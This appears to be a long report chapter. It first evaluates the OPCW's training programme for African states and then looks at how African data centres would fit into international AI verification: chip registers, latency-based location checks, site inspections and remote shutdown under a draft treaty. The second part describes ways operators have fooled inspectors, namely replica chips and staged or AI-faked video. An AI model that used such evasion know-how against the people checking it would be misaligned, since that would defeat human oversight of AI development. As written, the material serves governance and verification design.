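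A customs chemist at a port usually has to check whether the liquid in a drum matches its label, and has plenty of it to test. In the proficiency test, by contrast, laboratories must identify small amounts of chemicals in a dirty sample and provide proof that would stand up in an international dispute. Two customs laboratories from outside Africa entered the spring 2025 test. Italy's earned a D and India's sent its report too late, though both may still be good at routine customs checks.

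The Secretariat trains chemists from African customs laboratories. Four African states each sent one chemist to a course at the OPCW's centre in November 2024, and 12 more chemists attended a German-funded course in Athens in May 2025. No published grade shows how skilled the chemists are after this training.

The OPCW may already have a suitable test. In October 2024 the Secretariat and the Spanish laboratory held an induction workshop to prepare five Latin American institutions, including Colombia's tax and customs authority, for a scheme called Convention Chemical Analysis Competency Testing. It appears to be a step below the full proficiency test. The OPCW's report on laboratory projects up to August 2025 does not mention any African laboratory preparing for the scheme. If the 12 laboratories represented in Athens took part every year, the programme would have an outside measure of the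 competence of the chemists a customs officer is most likely to call.

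## Surveys, assessments and outside criticism

Customs officers and National Authority staff have no equivalent of the proficiency test that laboratories take, so the OPCW mostly judges the rest of the programme by asking the people it has trained. Their answers can reveal changes that counts of laws and training places miss, such as new decontamination areas in Ugandan emergency wards. But many respondents had travelled at the OPCW's expense and probably hoped to do so again, and the OPCW had a programme to renew, so both had reason to favour positive results.

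### The assessments of 2013 and 2016

The division of the Secretariat that runs the training also assessed it. By August 2013, when the OPCW published its assessment of the programme's second phase, each of the division's three branches had its own method of assessment. The branch for laws and customs gave participants a questionnaire asking about the event and how they had used what they learned, with extra questions on customs, declarations or legislation. The branch for peaceful chemistry tested chemists during and at the end of its laboratory course.

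The emergency-response branch did the most to assess its training. Participants filled in a form after the course, and the organisers judged how much they had learned. Four months and a year later, the branch sent questionnaires asking how participants were using the training at work.

This was a sensible system, but the Secretariat published almost none of its results. The assessment does not give the number of respondents, the response rate or any scores, although the division had counted 1,570 attendances at 100 events. It reports that "most" respondents found the activities on laws and customs satisfactory or better, and that coordination with the National Authority scored lowest.

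The most informative result comes from the regional emergency response projects, which were supposed to train instructors who would then run courses for their own ministries. The Secretariat had explained this to every country at the start, but after two to three years of projects in three subregions, it had "still no evidence that such training courses have been organised". This is credible because the Secretariat had little reason to publish a disappointing result about its own work.

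The OPCW's assessment of the third phase, in September 2016, contains less detail. The Secretariat described its method in one paragraph, mentioning feedback forms and questionnaires, and reused its 2013 wording about the "significant efforts" it had made to set up an assessment mechanism. It again did not give the number of respondents. The attendance figures are also inconsistent. The summary lists 844 African participants at 34 events, while the branches' figures add up to 871 participants at 55 events.

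The Secretariat now reported that first responders had developed "the knowledge and capacity to train others". It did not say whether any had done so, a question left open in 2013. The easiest result for an outsider to check was that two states had adopted complete laws in three years.

The Secretariat finished each assessment before the phase it covered had ended, and both times it announced that the programme would continue. It had little freedom to conclude otherwise, because the member states had called in April 2013 for the programme to continue.

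### The survey of people trained in 2019

In January 2020 the Secretariat wrote to all 391 Africans who had registered for its events in 2019 and asked what they had done since. It sent two reminders in May, and 211 people (54 per cent) replied. The OPCW called this the first targeted assessment of the programme's outcomes in its 13-year history. That seems inconsistent with the follow-up questionnaires of 2013, unless nobody had compiled the answers.

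The main results look impressive, but 180 of the 391 people did not reply. The table therefore includes the lowest and highest possible shares for the whole group, assuming that either none or all of the 180 had done the activity.

| What people reported doing | Share of those who replied | Lowest possible share of all trainees | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising awareness or sharing knowledge | 96.6% | 52% | 98% |
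| Keeping in contact with their National Authority | 86.6% | 47% | 93% |
| Organising or joining training at home | 69.8% | 38% | 84% |

The true shares are probably well below those in the second column, because people who have done something are more likely to answer a letter asking about it. The Secretariat could have narrowed the range by telephoning a random thirty or forty of the 180.

The categories were also generous. Giving a lecture or taking an active part in a relevant meeting counted as raising awareness, and the last row combines people who ran a course with people who attended one. However, trainees who attended a course in December 2019 had less than six months to do anything before the deadline, and the pandemic took up nearly half of that.

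The written comments are more useful because they describe specific actions. Former trainees reported that Togo had bought protective equipment for first responders and that Burundi was compiling an inventory of industries that use chemicals. Some in Nigeria and South Africa said that the annual declarations were better prepared. The Secretariat listed these actions by country but did not publish how many people had reported each one or whether it had checked any of them.

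A few of the answers can be compared with later events. A trainee in Ghana had reviewed the draft law before it went to parliament, and one in Kenya had advised on drafting. By July 2025, Ghana still had only a partial law and Kenya had none on record. Trainees in South Africa and Uganda felt more confident about entering the OPCW's proficiency tests. A South African laboratory entered the 2025 tests, but no Ugandan laboratory did. The answers may well be honest accounts of what people tried to do, but they are a poor guide to what governments and laboratories did next.

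In November 2020 the OPCW (2020) published the results in a bulletin for a wider audience. In it, Director-General Fernando Arias wrote that the feedback "has confirmed the effectiveness of the Programme". The survey cannot support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group of people without the training.

The bulletin also includes interviews with five former trainees, one from each African subregion. Austin Aluoch, a chemistry lecturer in Nairobi, took the OPCW's two-month course for chemists and engineers in 2013. He said that, despite his doctorate, he had not known about the Convention before his OPCW courses. Since then the Kenya Chemical Society, where he is national secretary, has held more than 40 workshops on chemical security. It has persuaded some universities to add the subject to their courses, and its experts have assessed risks at unregulated chemical businesses around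 the port of Mombasa.

The programme aims for results like this, but Aluoch is not a typical trainee. He had been vice-chair of one of the OPCW's advisory boards, and the OPCW selected him for the interview. A US State Department programme also partnered in the workshops, so the OPCW can claim only part of the credit.

The Secretariat also asked people what they needed to do more. Their first priority was contact with others in the field, including former trainees in their own country. Money and equipment came second, followed by support from employers or the National Authority. Some needed their employer's permission just to give a talk. The sixth-phase plan nevertheless dropped the employers' role.

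### An outside review of research grants

*IFS and OPCW Joint Support to African Scientists* (Åkerblom 2008) is the best-designed study of OPCW support in Africa, but it predates the programme's results. The OPCW commissioned it with the International Foundation for Science (IFS), an organisation based in Sweden that gives small grants to young researchers in developing countries. Malin Åkerblom had previously directed a chemistry support programme at Uppsala University.

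In October 2006 Åkerblom sent a questionnaire of about fifty questions to the 71 African scientists who had received joint grants of up to $12,000 each between 1998 and 2005. By her count, 54 people replied, or 77 per cent. Twenty-eight grantees also met in Nairobi that December to discuss the support they had received.

Åkerblom asked what the grantees would have done without the money, which is a better question than whether they were satisfied. Most said they would have tried to continue their research on a smaller scale or in a very different form. But a third of those from the poorest countries, with annual incomes below $600 per person, said they would have given up research. Thirty grantees had published more than 70 works based on the research, which an outsider could look up. The share in touch with other institutions in their own country at least monthly rose from 32 to 77 per cent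 after the grant.

There were also signs of dependence. Twenty-two of the 54 had never had another funder, and 37 were relying mainly on the joint grant.

Their main obstacles were a lack of money and equipment, and repairs were a recurring difficulty. From a list of 22 kinds of support, 72 per cent chose a grant for expensive equipment. Donated second-hand equipment was among the least popular choices, although the OPCW runs a scheme to supply it. In 2013 the Secretariat reported "positive feedback" on that scheme from recipients, who may have been grateful for a used instrument and still have preferred the money for a new one.

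Åkerblom recommended repeated practical training in maintenance at the grantees' own institutions. The OPCW's plan for 2014–2016 promised technical support for broken instruments, and in 2020 the Secretariat invited donors to fund a maintenance course for €66,700. The first maintenance course took place in Poland in December 2024, 16 years after Åkerblom's recommendation.

Åkerblom was not fully independent, because both funders helped revise the questionnaire and an OPCW official commented on the manuscript. She also surveyed only successful applicants, though about three in four applicants were unsuccessful and could have provided a comparison. Her findings mostly concern research on plants, crops and pollution, and we can learn little from them about customs or legislation. In 2022 the OPCW was still funding eight African projects with the foundation.

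### Why implementation stays weak

The OPCW's plans also include its own explanations for weak implementation, so readers can see which problems have lasted. In 2014 the Secretariat listed eight reasons, and it named some of them again in the February 2020 plan for the fifth phase. In *Strengthening the Chemical Weapons Convention in Africa* (2024), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Kudakwashe Mapako, a researcher at the African Center for Science and International Security, summarised the problems that the sixth phase was meant to address. For 2025 and 2026 the evidence comes from the count of laws and the topics of two OPCW meetings.

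| Problem | 2014 | 2020 | 2022–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Authorities lack money and staff | Named | Named | A lack of technical expertise | – |
| No legal basis for enforcement | Named | Named | Named | 27 states without complete laws |
| Ministers and parliaments do not give it priority | Named, along with poor access to them | Governments ask for help in winning over policymakers | "Lack of urgency and political will" | Delegates in Windhoek practise persuading colleagues |
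| Trained staff leave | – | Named | Drafts stall when staff leave | – |
| Weak coordination between national bodies | – | Named | – | On the agenda in Monrovia |

(A dash in the last column is weak evidence that a problem has gone away, because a meeting's agenda is not a diagnosis.)

The lack of a legal basis for enforcing the Convention is the clearest case of a lasting problem. In 2014 the Secretariat wrote that delays in passing laws "deny many National Authorities the legal basis" to enforce it. In 2020 it repeated the sentence but changed "deny" to "continue to deny".

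A National Authority is often a small office within one ministry, and its staff may have no way to get a bill onto the cabinet's agenda. In 2014 the Secretariat called this a bottleneck and proposed that some National Authorities draw up advocacy plans. The 2025 Windhoek conference still focused largely on persuasion.

Money is harder for the programme to influence. The OPCW can train an official, but it cannot create a second post in her office or pay for her to visit a factory. Staff turnover makes this worse, because some of the training is lost each time an official leaves. The Secretariat did not list turnover as an obstacle in 2014, but planned for it by encouraging National Authorities to send at least one new staff member a year to its basic course. If offices lose staff at that rate, much of the training only maintains existing capacity. That is a reasonable argument for a permanent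 programme, but it also means another phase of the same courses will probably not leave African governments much better staffed.

National Authorities may have become more aware of the help the OPCW can offer. In 2014 many did not know what was available, but this was not among the problems listed in 2020, and 47 of the 52 African members took part in activities over the next three years.

Weak coordination appears in both the trainees' answers and the official plans. Coordination received the lowest score in the 2013 assessment, and in 2020 trainees ranked contacts with others as their greatest need. The programme for the June 2026 meeting in Monrovia included a session on using mentorships to "revitalise" working relationships between National Authorities and other bodies. Courses abroad bring together officials from different countries, but a Kenyan customs officer, for example, mainly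 needs contacts within Kenya.

### Training that countries can run themselves

By 2020 African emergency responders had received what the Secretariat called extensive training over four phases, but it concluded that "few countries have built the capacity to sustain independent training in this field". This closely matches the 2013 finding that instructors had not organised courses in their own countries.

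Seven months later, the Secretariat published its survey of people trained in 2019, in which former trainees from 25 African states reported passing on emergency-response skills through meetings, courses or exercises. This seems to contradict the earlier evidence, but someone can teach colleagues once without having the budget, equipment and staff to run a course every year. East African instructors taught a course in Zambia in 2023, which suggests that some countries have since made progress, although it was still an OPCW course.

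The Secretariat concluded in 2020 that "continued international assistance, therefore, remains needed". The same evidence could also support changing that assistance. A government that receives free places on foreign courses every year has less reason to pay for its own courses, so the OPCW could gradually shift its money towards national training schools that agree to cover a growing share of the costs. Poorer governments might then drop out, leaving their responders with no training. The Secretariat does not compare these options in its published plans.

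### The needs surveys and the customs plans

Before each recent phase, the Secretariat has asked African governments what they need. It ran the survey for the fifth phase from February to April 2019 and discussed the answers with National Authorities in Addis Ababa in June. Governments asked for help with drafting laws, training customs services, improving laboratories and getting at least one African laboratory designated. The phase's objectives followed from these requests, but the Secretariat's summary does not show how many governments answered or how they ranked their needs.

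The survey for the seventh phase began in March 2025. The OPCW's February call for nominations for the Monrovia meeting lists the survey's outcome as a topic for the last day, 11 June 2026, more than five months after the phase started, but contains no findings.

The second day included an assessment of the plans that customs officers take home from their courses. In 2020 the Secretariat was adapting its event-management software to send such plans to participants automatically. Six years later, the assessment of the customs plans was still "preliminary", according to the call. The pandemic probably caused some of the delay, since it disrupted the courses just as the system was starting.

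The two states due to present alongside the Secretariat probably have progress to report, so their presentations would be weak evidence about the other states. It would be more useful to know how many officers received a plan, how many carried out each action, and how often a supervisor or the National Authority confirmed it. Even low figures would help, because they would show where officers get stuck.

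### Criticism from African researchers

Published criticism of the programme is mild and mostly concerns who takes part. In their 2011 brief, Broodryk and Stott described the first phase as a success but were worried about legislation. Only 22 per cent of African members then had laws covering all the key areas, according to a figure from the head of the OPCW's training division. (This predates the current yardstick, so it is not comparable with later counts.)

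They proposed an African forum on the Convention, modelled on one for nuclear regulators, to connect diplomats, scientists, industry associations and campaigners. They also wanted the African Union to do more, and African non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to help draft laws, lobby parliaments and monitor the chemical trade and the OPCW itself. They were sympathetic critics. Their brief was an edited version of a paper the OPCW was due to publish, and Norway, a donor to the programme, had funded their research.

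Some later changes resemble these proposals, though the brief may not have prompted them. In 2020 the OPCW set up a Facebook group for African chemists and officials, which soon had more than 500 members. It carries news of courses, grants and jobs, so it is more a noticeboard than a forum for regulators. That year the Secretariat also drew up a plan to work more closely with the African Union Commission. It asked donors for €71,500 to bring influential members of the Pan-African Parliament into its visitors' programme and €41,800 for a legal workshop for African parliamentary institutions. Broodryk and Stott had suggested reaching that parliament through NGOs.

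Thirteen years after their brief, Mapako wrote that the OPCW still did too little with African civil society and that its limited consultation could look like "tokenism". NGOs need approval from the Secretariat and member states to attend the annual conference, and he noted that Syria had used this process to object to some NGOs. Many African groups also cannot afford to travel to The Hague. He proposed a fund for civil society. A rotating committee of member states would choose the recipients, and the Secretariat would only manage the budget.

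Mapako's centre runs training on the Convention and could benefit from such a fund. He also gave no figures for how many African groups had applied to attend and been turned away. But the programme's structure supports his main point. The founding note of 2007 asked the Secretariat to reach out to civil society, yet NGOs have no seat on the Steering Committee. The Secretariat's 2020 list of partners included UN bodies, customs services, universities and laboratories, but no NGOs. The Secretariat invited each National Authority to nominate one delegate to the 2026 meeting in Monrovia, where the agenda had a session on meetings with the chemical industry but none on civil society.

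Involving more NGOs could help with the problem of uninterested ministers, because a local group can keep lobbying a parliament after the OPCW's visitors have left. It would not necessarily make customs officers better at their jobs. NGOs could also ask the OPCW for the figures missing from its assessments. Criticism from Broodryk and Stott and from Mapako cannot replace those figures, because none of them tested whether the training works.

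### The OPCW's evaluation office

The OPCW's Office of Internal Oversight audits the organisation's finances and evaluates its programmes. The United Nations Evaluation Group (UNEG), a network of evaluation offices in the UN system, has published two profiles of the office. In the newer one, UNEG gives the office's mission as "independent, credible and useful evaluations" and notes that the office follows UNEG's standards.

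The older profile, UNEG's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, is more detailed, though much of its information dates from around 2011. The office then had one evaluator and spent about $122,000 a year on evaluation, roughly 0.13 per cent of the OPCW's expenditure. It did not use panels of outside experts to review its work, and its teams did not include professionals from the countries concerned. The office's director reported to the Director-General, who approved its annual programme of work and alone could send its evaluations to the governing body. The office did not put its studies online.

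An office like this is more independent than the training division because it does not run the courses, but it still answers to the person who presents the Africa Programme to member states. According to the OPCW, in 2019 the office completed five audits, on subjects such as staff travel and software licences, and one evaluation, of the organisation's committees. None of the six was on the Africa Programme, although its fourth phase was ending and the Secretariat was designing the fifth.

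No independent evaluation of the whole programme seems to have been published. The Secretariat's reports of 2013, 2016 and 2020 cite the Secretariat's own assessments and, for research grants, a study done with the foundation that funded the grants. The oversight office may have examined the programme in another year, but outsiders could not read the result if the office still keeps its studies offline.

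## African data centres and the tasks AI verification would create

African governments may one day have to help check compliance with an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), and several are now trying to attract the data centres it would cover. AI verification means checking which AI systems people train or run, and on which computers, against agreed rules. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so proposals for verification start with the chips and the buildings that hold them. The host state is the country where such a building stands.

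### Announced projects and running sites

African data centres have about 409 megawatts (MW) of capacity in operation, according to *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects*, on the news site iAfrica. That is 0.6 per cent of the world's total, by the estimate in Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). The International Monetary Fund counts about 160 data centres in sub-Saharan Africa, nearly half of them in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya, according to Nairametrics' *Top 15 African countries with the most data centres in 2026* (2026). The continent's sites are therefore small, averaging at most about 2.6 MW each. Most of them probably do ordinary business computing.

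The new projects are much larger on paper:

| Country | Project and who is behind it | Planned power | Power in use | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Olkaria: Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company | 100 MW, later up to 1,000 MW | None | – | Stalled by May 2026 |
| Kenya | Mombasa: Amaco Energy Group, a Greek company | – | None | – | Proposal, August 2026 |
| Morocco | Nexus AI Factory, near Casablanca: several partners | 500 MW | None | Nvidia Blackwell | Announced April 2026, no timetable by September |
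| South Africa | Two very large sites in Cape Town | About 174 MW together | None | – | City approval by July 2026, legal challenge since |
| South Africa | Cassava Technologies, an African cloud company | – | – | About 3,000 from Nvidia | First phase of a five-country plan, November 2026 |
| Nigeria | AI data centre in Lagos | – | – | – | Opened in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Egypt | Africa Data Centres Egypt: Vodafone Business, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric | 20 MW, later 200 MW | None | Nvidia | Agreements signed 8 September 2026 |

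Only the Lagos site has clearly opened. Mondaq's *AI Infrastructure Becomes Africa's Next Strategic Investment Battleground* (2026) calls it "hyperscale-ready", which means that it has room to grow but gives little indication of how many AI chips are working there. The Cape Town figure comes from Whitehead's *Cape Town Approves Two Hyperscale Data Centres Totalling ~174MW* (2026). "Hyperscale" refers to size, so those buildings may end up doing mostly ordinary cloud computing.

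Kenya has waited longest for its data centre. President William Ruto announced the Olkaria project in May 2024, and the partners signed a letter of intent for a site with an initial 100 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft and G42 to build geothermal powered data center in Kenya*. It was due to open by May 2026, but that month Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) described it as unlikely to go ahead. Ruto had said the centre would need about 1,000 MW, when Kenya had roughly 3,000 MW installed, according to ThinkGeoEnergy's *Kenya suspends plans for Microsoft’s geothermal powered data centre*.

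Power is probably not the whole explanation. Kenya has 3,192 MW installed and a record peak demand of 2,316 MW, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Data-centre Capacity And Data Sovereignty Across Africa* (2026). The remaining 876 MW is too little for the full project but ample for the first 100 MW, unless the investors wanted the full amount promised from the start or the lines could not carry it. Microsoft cut engineering jobs in Nairobi in October but has not indicated that this affects its investment plans, according to *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (2026). Amaco's proposed $1.5 billion data centre in Mombasa would not use the grid (Whitehead, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*, 2026).

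Judging by their budgets, the first AI clusters will probably be much smaller than the headline power figures. Cassava plans to install 12,000 Nvidia processors in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco for up to $720 million, according to The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries* (2026). That is about $60,000 per processor, including supporting equipment. At that price, the initial $1.2 billion for Morocco's Nexus project would buy some 20,000 processors. A 10 MW site can run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Newer chips use more electricity, so 20,000 of them might need 20 to 40 MW. Reaching the project's 500 MW target would take many times the present budget.

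Egypt's project has the clearest division of work. Vodafone will bring customers and cloud services, Cassava will operate the site, and Elsewedy will build it and supply the power (Williams, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, 2026). The first 20 MW should cost $200 million over three years. Days before the announcement, Washington had been pushing an American offer against a bid from China's Huawei (Khaleej Times, *Egypt to build its first large-scale AI data centre using Nvidia technology*, 2026). Zambia has chosen Huawei as a partner for its national AI data centre. The choice of supplier matters for verification because the exporting country knows what it sold, and American export checks would probably not cover a site full of Huawei processors.

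### What is in force

No international AI agreement in force appears to require a country to admit inspectors to a data centre. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention binds the states that join it, but it creates no inspectorate and relies on domestic oversight and reports to a conference of members.

The newest texts are voluntary. In November 2026, governments including Canada, Japan and Norway and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic supported a France-led declaration. They agreed to share more information about serious incidents, but the declaration is not binding, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. That month ten countries also signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. None of them is African, according to the list in News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

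In September, President Trump rejected international regulation of AI in his speech to the United Nations (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). That same week, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). An agreement with inspections therefore looks unlikely soon while the United States, which designs most AI chips, opposes one.

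American export law is the closest thing to data-centre verification today. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls sensitive exports, can inspect chips abroad to check that the buyer still has them. It also approves certain foreign data centres as "validated end users", which must keep an inventory of their chips and report twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Host states sign nothing under these rules, and the reports go to the US government.

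### Who would do what

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorted their measures by purpose. Some are meant to keep monitored sites from breaking the rules, some to ensure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and some to find undeclared chips. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and five have operators report how they use their computers.

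| Task | Operator | Host state | Exporting state | International body | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and large sites | Lists its chips | Adds customs and building records | Adds export records | Keeps the register | Proposed |
| Declarations of chips and their use | Files them | Collects them or passes them on | Receives reports from validated data centres | Compares them with the register | US rule for some sites, otherwise proposed |
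| Checks on buyers and customers | Checks its cloud customers | Opens company records | Requires its exporters to check buyers | Could set common rules | Exporters check buyers now |
| Remote checks by camera or signal | Connects the equipment | Allows it on its territory | Could require it as a condition of sale | Runs it under a treaty | Mostly proposed |
| Site visits | Admits inspectors and shows records | Gives a right of entry and sends an escort | Sends export officers | Sends inspectors under a treaty | Export checks exist, treaty visits are proposed |
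| Search for undeclared sites | – | Shares electricity and building data | Shares satellite images and sales records | Puts the evidence together | Proposed |

The host state's column is partly inference, because Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and sovereignty questions out of their analysis, and Avellar and Grunewald divide the work among BIS, exporters and independent auditors. (The auditors would need official accreditation, for which no system exists yet.) But inspectors need a legal right to enter, and a foreign agency cannot grant it by itself.

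### Two thousand chips for Nairobi

Suppose a cloud company in Nairobi orders 2,000 AI processors from an American manufacturer. Before the sale, the exporter checks who owns the company and whether its business fits the declared use. An order that size from a small web-hosting firm should raise questions. The chips may then pass through a distributor and a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald write that tracing them through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to those companies' records. The host state could help trace the chips before anyone visits a data centre.

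An invoice at the port of Mombasa may describe the goods only as servers. As with the ink maker's solvent, the name is less useful than a number, here the serial number on each chip. A customs officer could check the quantity and a few serial numbers against the shipping papers and send the list to a register. The officer would need only an instruction to do this and somewhere to send the result, not an understanding of AI.

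Once the chips are running, the operator keeps a log and reports from it. An outsider can also check a chip's approximate location by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server that sent the message. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and cheap, though it has limited use while chips are in transit or storage.

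Estimating a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a trusted server works best when the server is nearby. If the closest server is in southern Europe and the reply takes 130 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 13,000 kilometres of it. That range includes China, and American export controls are meant to keep the most advanced chips out of China. Kenya could contribute inexpensively by hosting a trusted server in Nairobi.

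Before a site visit, the company sends its licence, inventory and floor plan. Inspectors then compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory. The sample can be small, so this takes few people. If 100 of the 2,000 chips were missing, inspectors who checked 60 places chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

It is harder to establish that a machine is real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly fooled inspectors with non-working replicas bearing genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and checking everyone's credentials beforehand. A local official might have caught the impostor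 by telephoning the law firm, so a host state can help even when the technical inspectors are foreign.

Remote video would be cheaper than visits, but operators could stage the scene or use AI to fake the footage. To address this, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors install their own cameras. These would point at the chips to show whether anyone removes or swaps them.

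### How heavy the work could become

Some proposals would require almost nothing of Africa. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a plan for trial inspections of only the largest clusters, where inspectors might look at just a few randomly chosen racks to protect trade secrets. Probably no AI cluster running in Africa today would qualify. Cassava's 12,000 processors, spread over five countries, would amount to about 0.06 per cent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

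At the other extreme, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require members to accept continuous checks at every declared cluster above a set size. An international technical body would choose the methods, which include measuring power and network traffic and rerunning some of the operator's work to confirm its reports. The treaty's executive council could also switch off chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. Egypt would find this hard to accept, because its partners are promoting its project as a "sovereign" AI data centre, yet a ministry that runs its services there would depend on a foreign council's consent.

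A permanent inspectorate also needs staff. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), ordinary physical inspection needs no new technology but is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An African state with one large site might manage with an escort and a few officials. A regime that covered many small sites would need far more people, and the number depends mostly on where the treaty sets its threshold.

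Small sites are also harder to detect by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, largely by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Satellites could therefore pick out Morocco's planned site or the Cape Town buildings. Cassava's first 3,000 processors might need only 3 to 6 MW, and from above they would be hard to tell apart from other equipment in the same building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips.

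For sites that small, the best evidence may be records held locally, such as customs entries, building permits and electricity accounts. A utility can see that a warehouse has started to use four megawatts day and night. But a site with its own power plant, as Amaco proposes for Mombasa, would not appear in the national grid's accounts, so the power plant's licence would be the better record.

### Which offices could act today

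None of the five countries has an office whose job is to count AI chips. The closest body is probably the data protection office, because the data protection law already covers computers in private buildings. *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, also gives data protection laws a key role in regulating AI in Africa.

| Country | Data protection office | Its law | Power to enter or demand records |
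|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Office of the Data Protection Commissioner | Data Protection Act, 2019 | Entry and search with a court warrant |
| Morocco | National commission for the protection of personal data (CNDP) | Law 09-08, 2009 | Authorised agents may ask for access to premises and collect documents |
| South Africa | Information Regulator | Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013 | Entry and search with a warrant from a judge or magistrate |
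| Nigeria | Nigeria Data Protection Commission | Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023 | Search with a judge's warrant |
| Egypt | Personal Data Protection Centre | Law 151 of 2020 | The justice minister can give its staff law-enforcement powers |

These powers exist to protect personal data. Under this law, a Kenyan judge could grant a warrant on evidence that a company was misusing customers' records, but not on a mismatch in a foreign chip register. An operator could also run a large training job without breaking any privacy rule. Using these offices for AI verification would therefore require an amendment, or at least a regulation where the law allows one. The offices' current headcount would be a poor guide to whether they could do the work, because they hired people to handle complaints about personal data and few of them are likely to have inspected a server.

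Each country also has a communications regulator, such as the Communications Authority of Kenya or the Nigerian Communications Commission. These bodies license telephone and internet companies and employ engineers, so they may have more of the right skills. But a data centre that sells computing power and carries no public traffic may not need a licence from them, in which case they would have little authority over it.

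Customs services have the strongest powers over the chips themselves. In all five countries they already work at the ports, and they can open crates and demand import papers without any new law on AI. They have less control once the goods clear customs, because officers who may audit an importer's records for unpaid duty have no general right to see what the machines are doing. A practical arrangement might have customs check arriving chips and another office oversee operating data centres, but someone would need to coordinate the two. The Convention gives the coordinating job to the National Authority, and no office in these five countries does it for AI.

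New AI laws could fill some of these gaps, but they are at an early stage. South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy and was aiming for a revised one in January 2027. Fewer than half of African countries had an AI strategy or regulation approved or in preparation, according to the Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. A strategy is not a law and would not give inspectors the legal right to enter a site.

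### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's governing council of ministers adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024. The strategy is mainly a development plan covering farming, health, education, skills and investment, and it lists data centres among the things Africa needs to build. Six African countries had their own AI strategies at the time, but Egypt was the only one of the five countries in the table above that did.

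The strategy's chapters on governance, safety and global cooperation contain no register of chips and no inspection of data centres. They do include several kinds of oversight:

- independent national institutions that would oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and give people a remedy when things go wrong;
- public registers of the AI systems in use in each country, with the people they affect, any incidents and a way to complain;
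- a regional AI Ethics Board, which would review applications from research groups that want to develop new large-scale AI systems with significant effects on African societies;
- a centre of excellence to analyse risks to politics and critical infrastructure.

The registers would list AI applications, such as a system that assesses loans, but not the machines that run them. A foreign company could train a model in Casablanca for customers in Europe without appearing in any register. The Ethics Board comes closer to verification, because it would look at large projects before they start. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would similarly require an authority's approval before a large training run. But the African Union describes a body that reviews requests for approval, and without a count of chips that body could not tell whether a group had trained a large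 system without applying.

The national oversight institutions are more promising. A government that gives one the right to demand records from AI developers could later extend that right to cover data-centre operators' records. The African Union also wants governments to begin by amending and enforcing existing laws, including those on data protection and cybersecurity. That approach suits countries with few specialists, but governments would have to extend these laws to cover chips.

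President João Lourenço of Angola told the United Nations in September 2026 that Africans should have a voice in AI governance, and Kenya has called for developing countries to be "co-authors, not mere rule-takers", according to The Standard's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules*. The strategy lists some of the obstacles: most meetings take place in rich countries, travel is expensive, and few African officials have the technical background to follow the discussions. The African Union Commission is supposed to coordinate a common position, including on "future planetary and existential risks of AI".

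African governments have some seats in international AI bodies. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chairs a 40-member commission that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July 2026, and its members include the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo (Munga 2026, *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*). The commission's task is to find ways to build trust in AI and widen its use, so it is not a place to negotiate inspections. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, describes the first UN-wide dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva the same month, as an attempt to include countries with less AI capacity.

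The strategy's first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up governance bodies and writing national strategies. So far governments have concentrated on growth, investment and competitiveness, according to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*. The African Union will review the strategy in 2027 and begin the main projects in 2028. A government that expects to host a large AI site could use the review to propose a register of such sites, built at first from the permits and import papers it already holds.

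## What the chemical record suggests for AI verification

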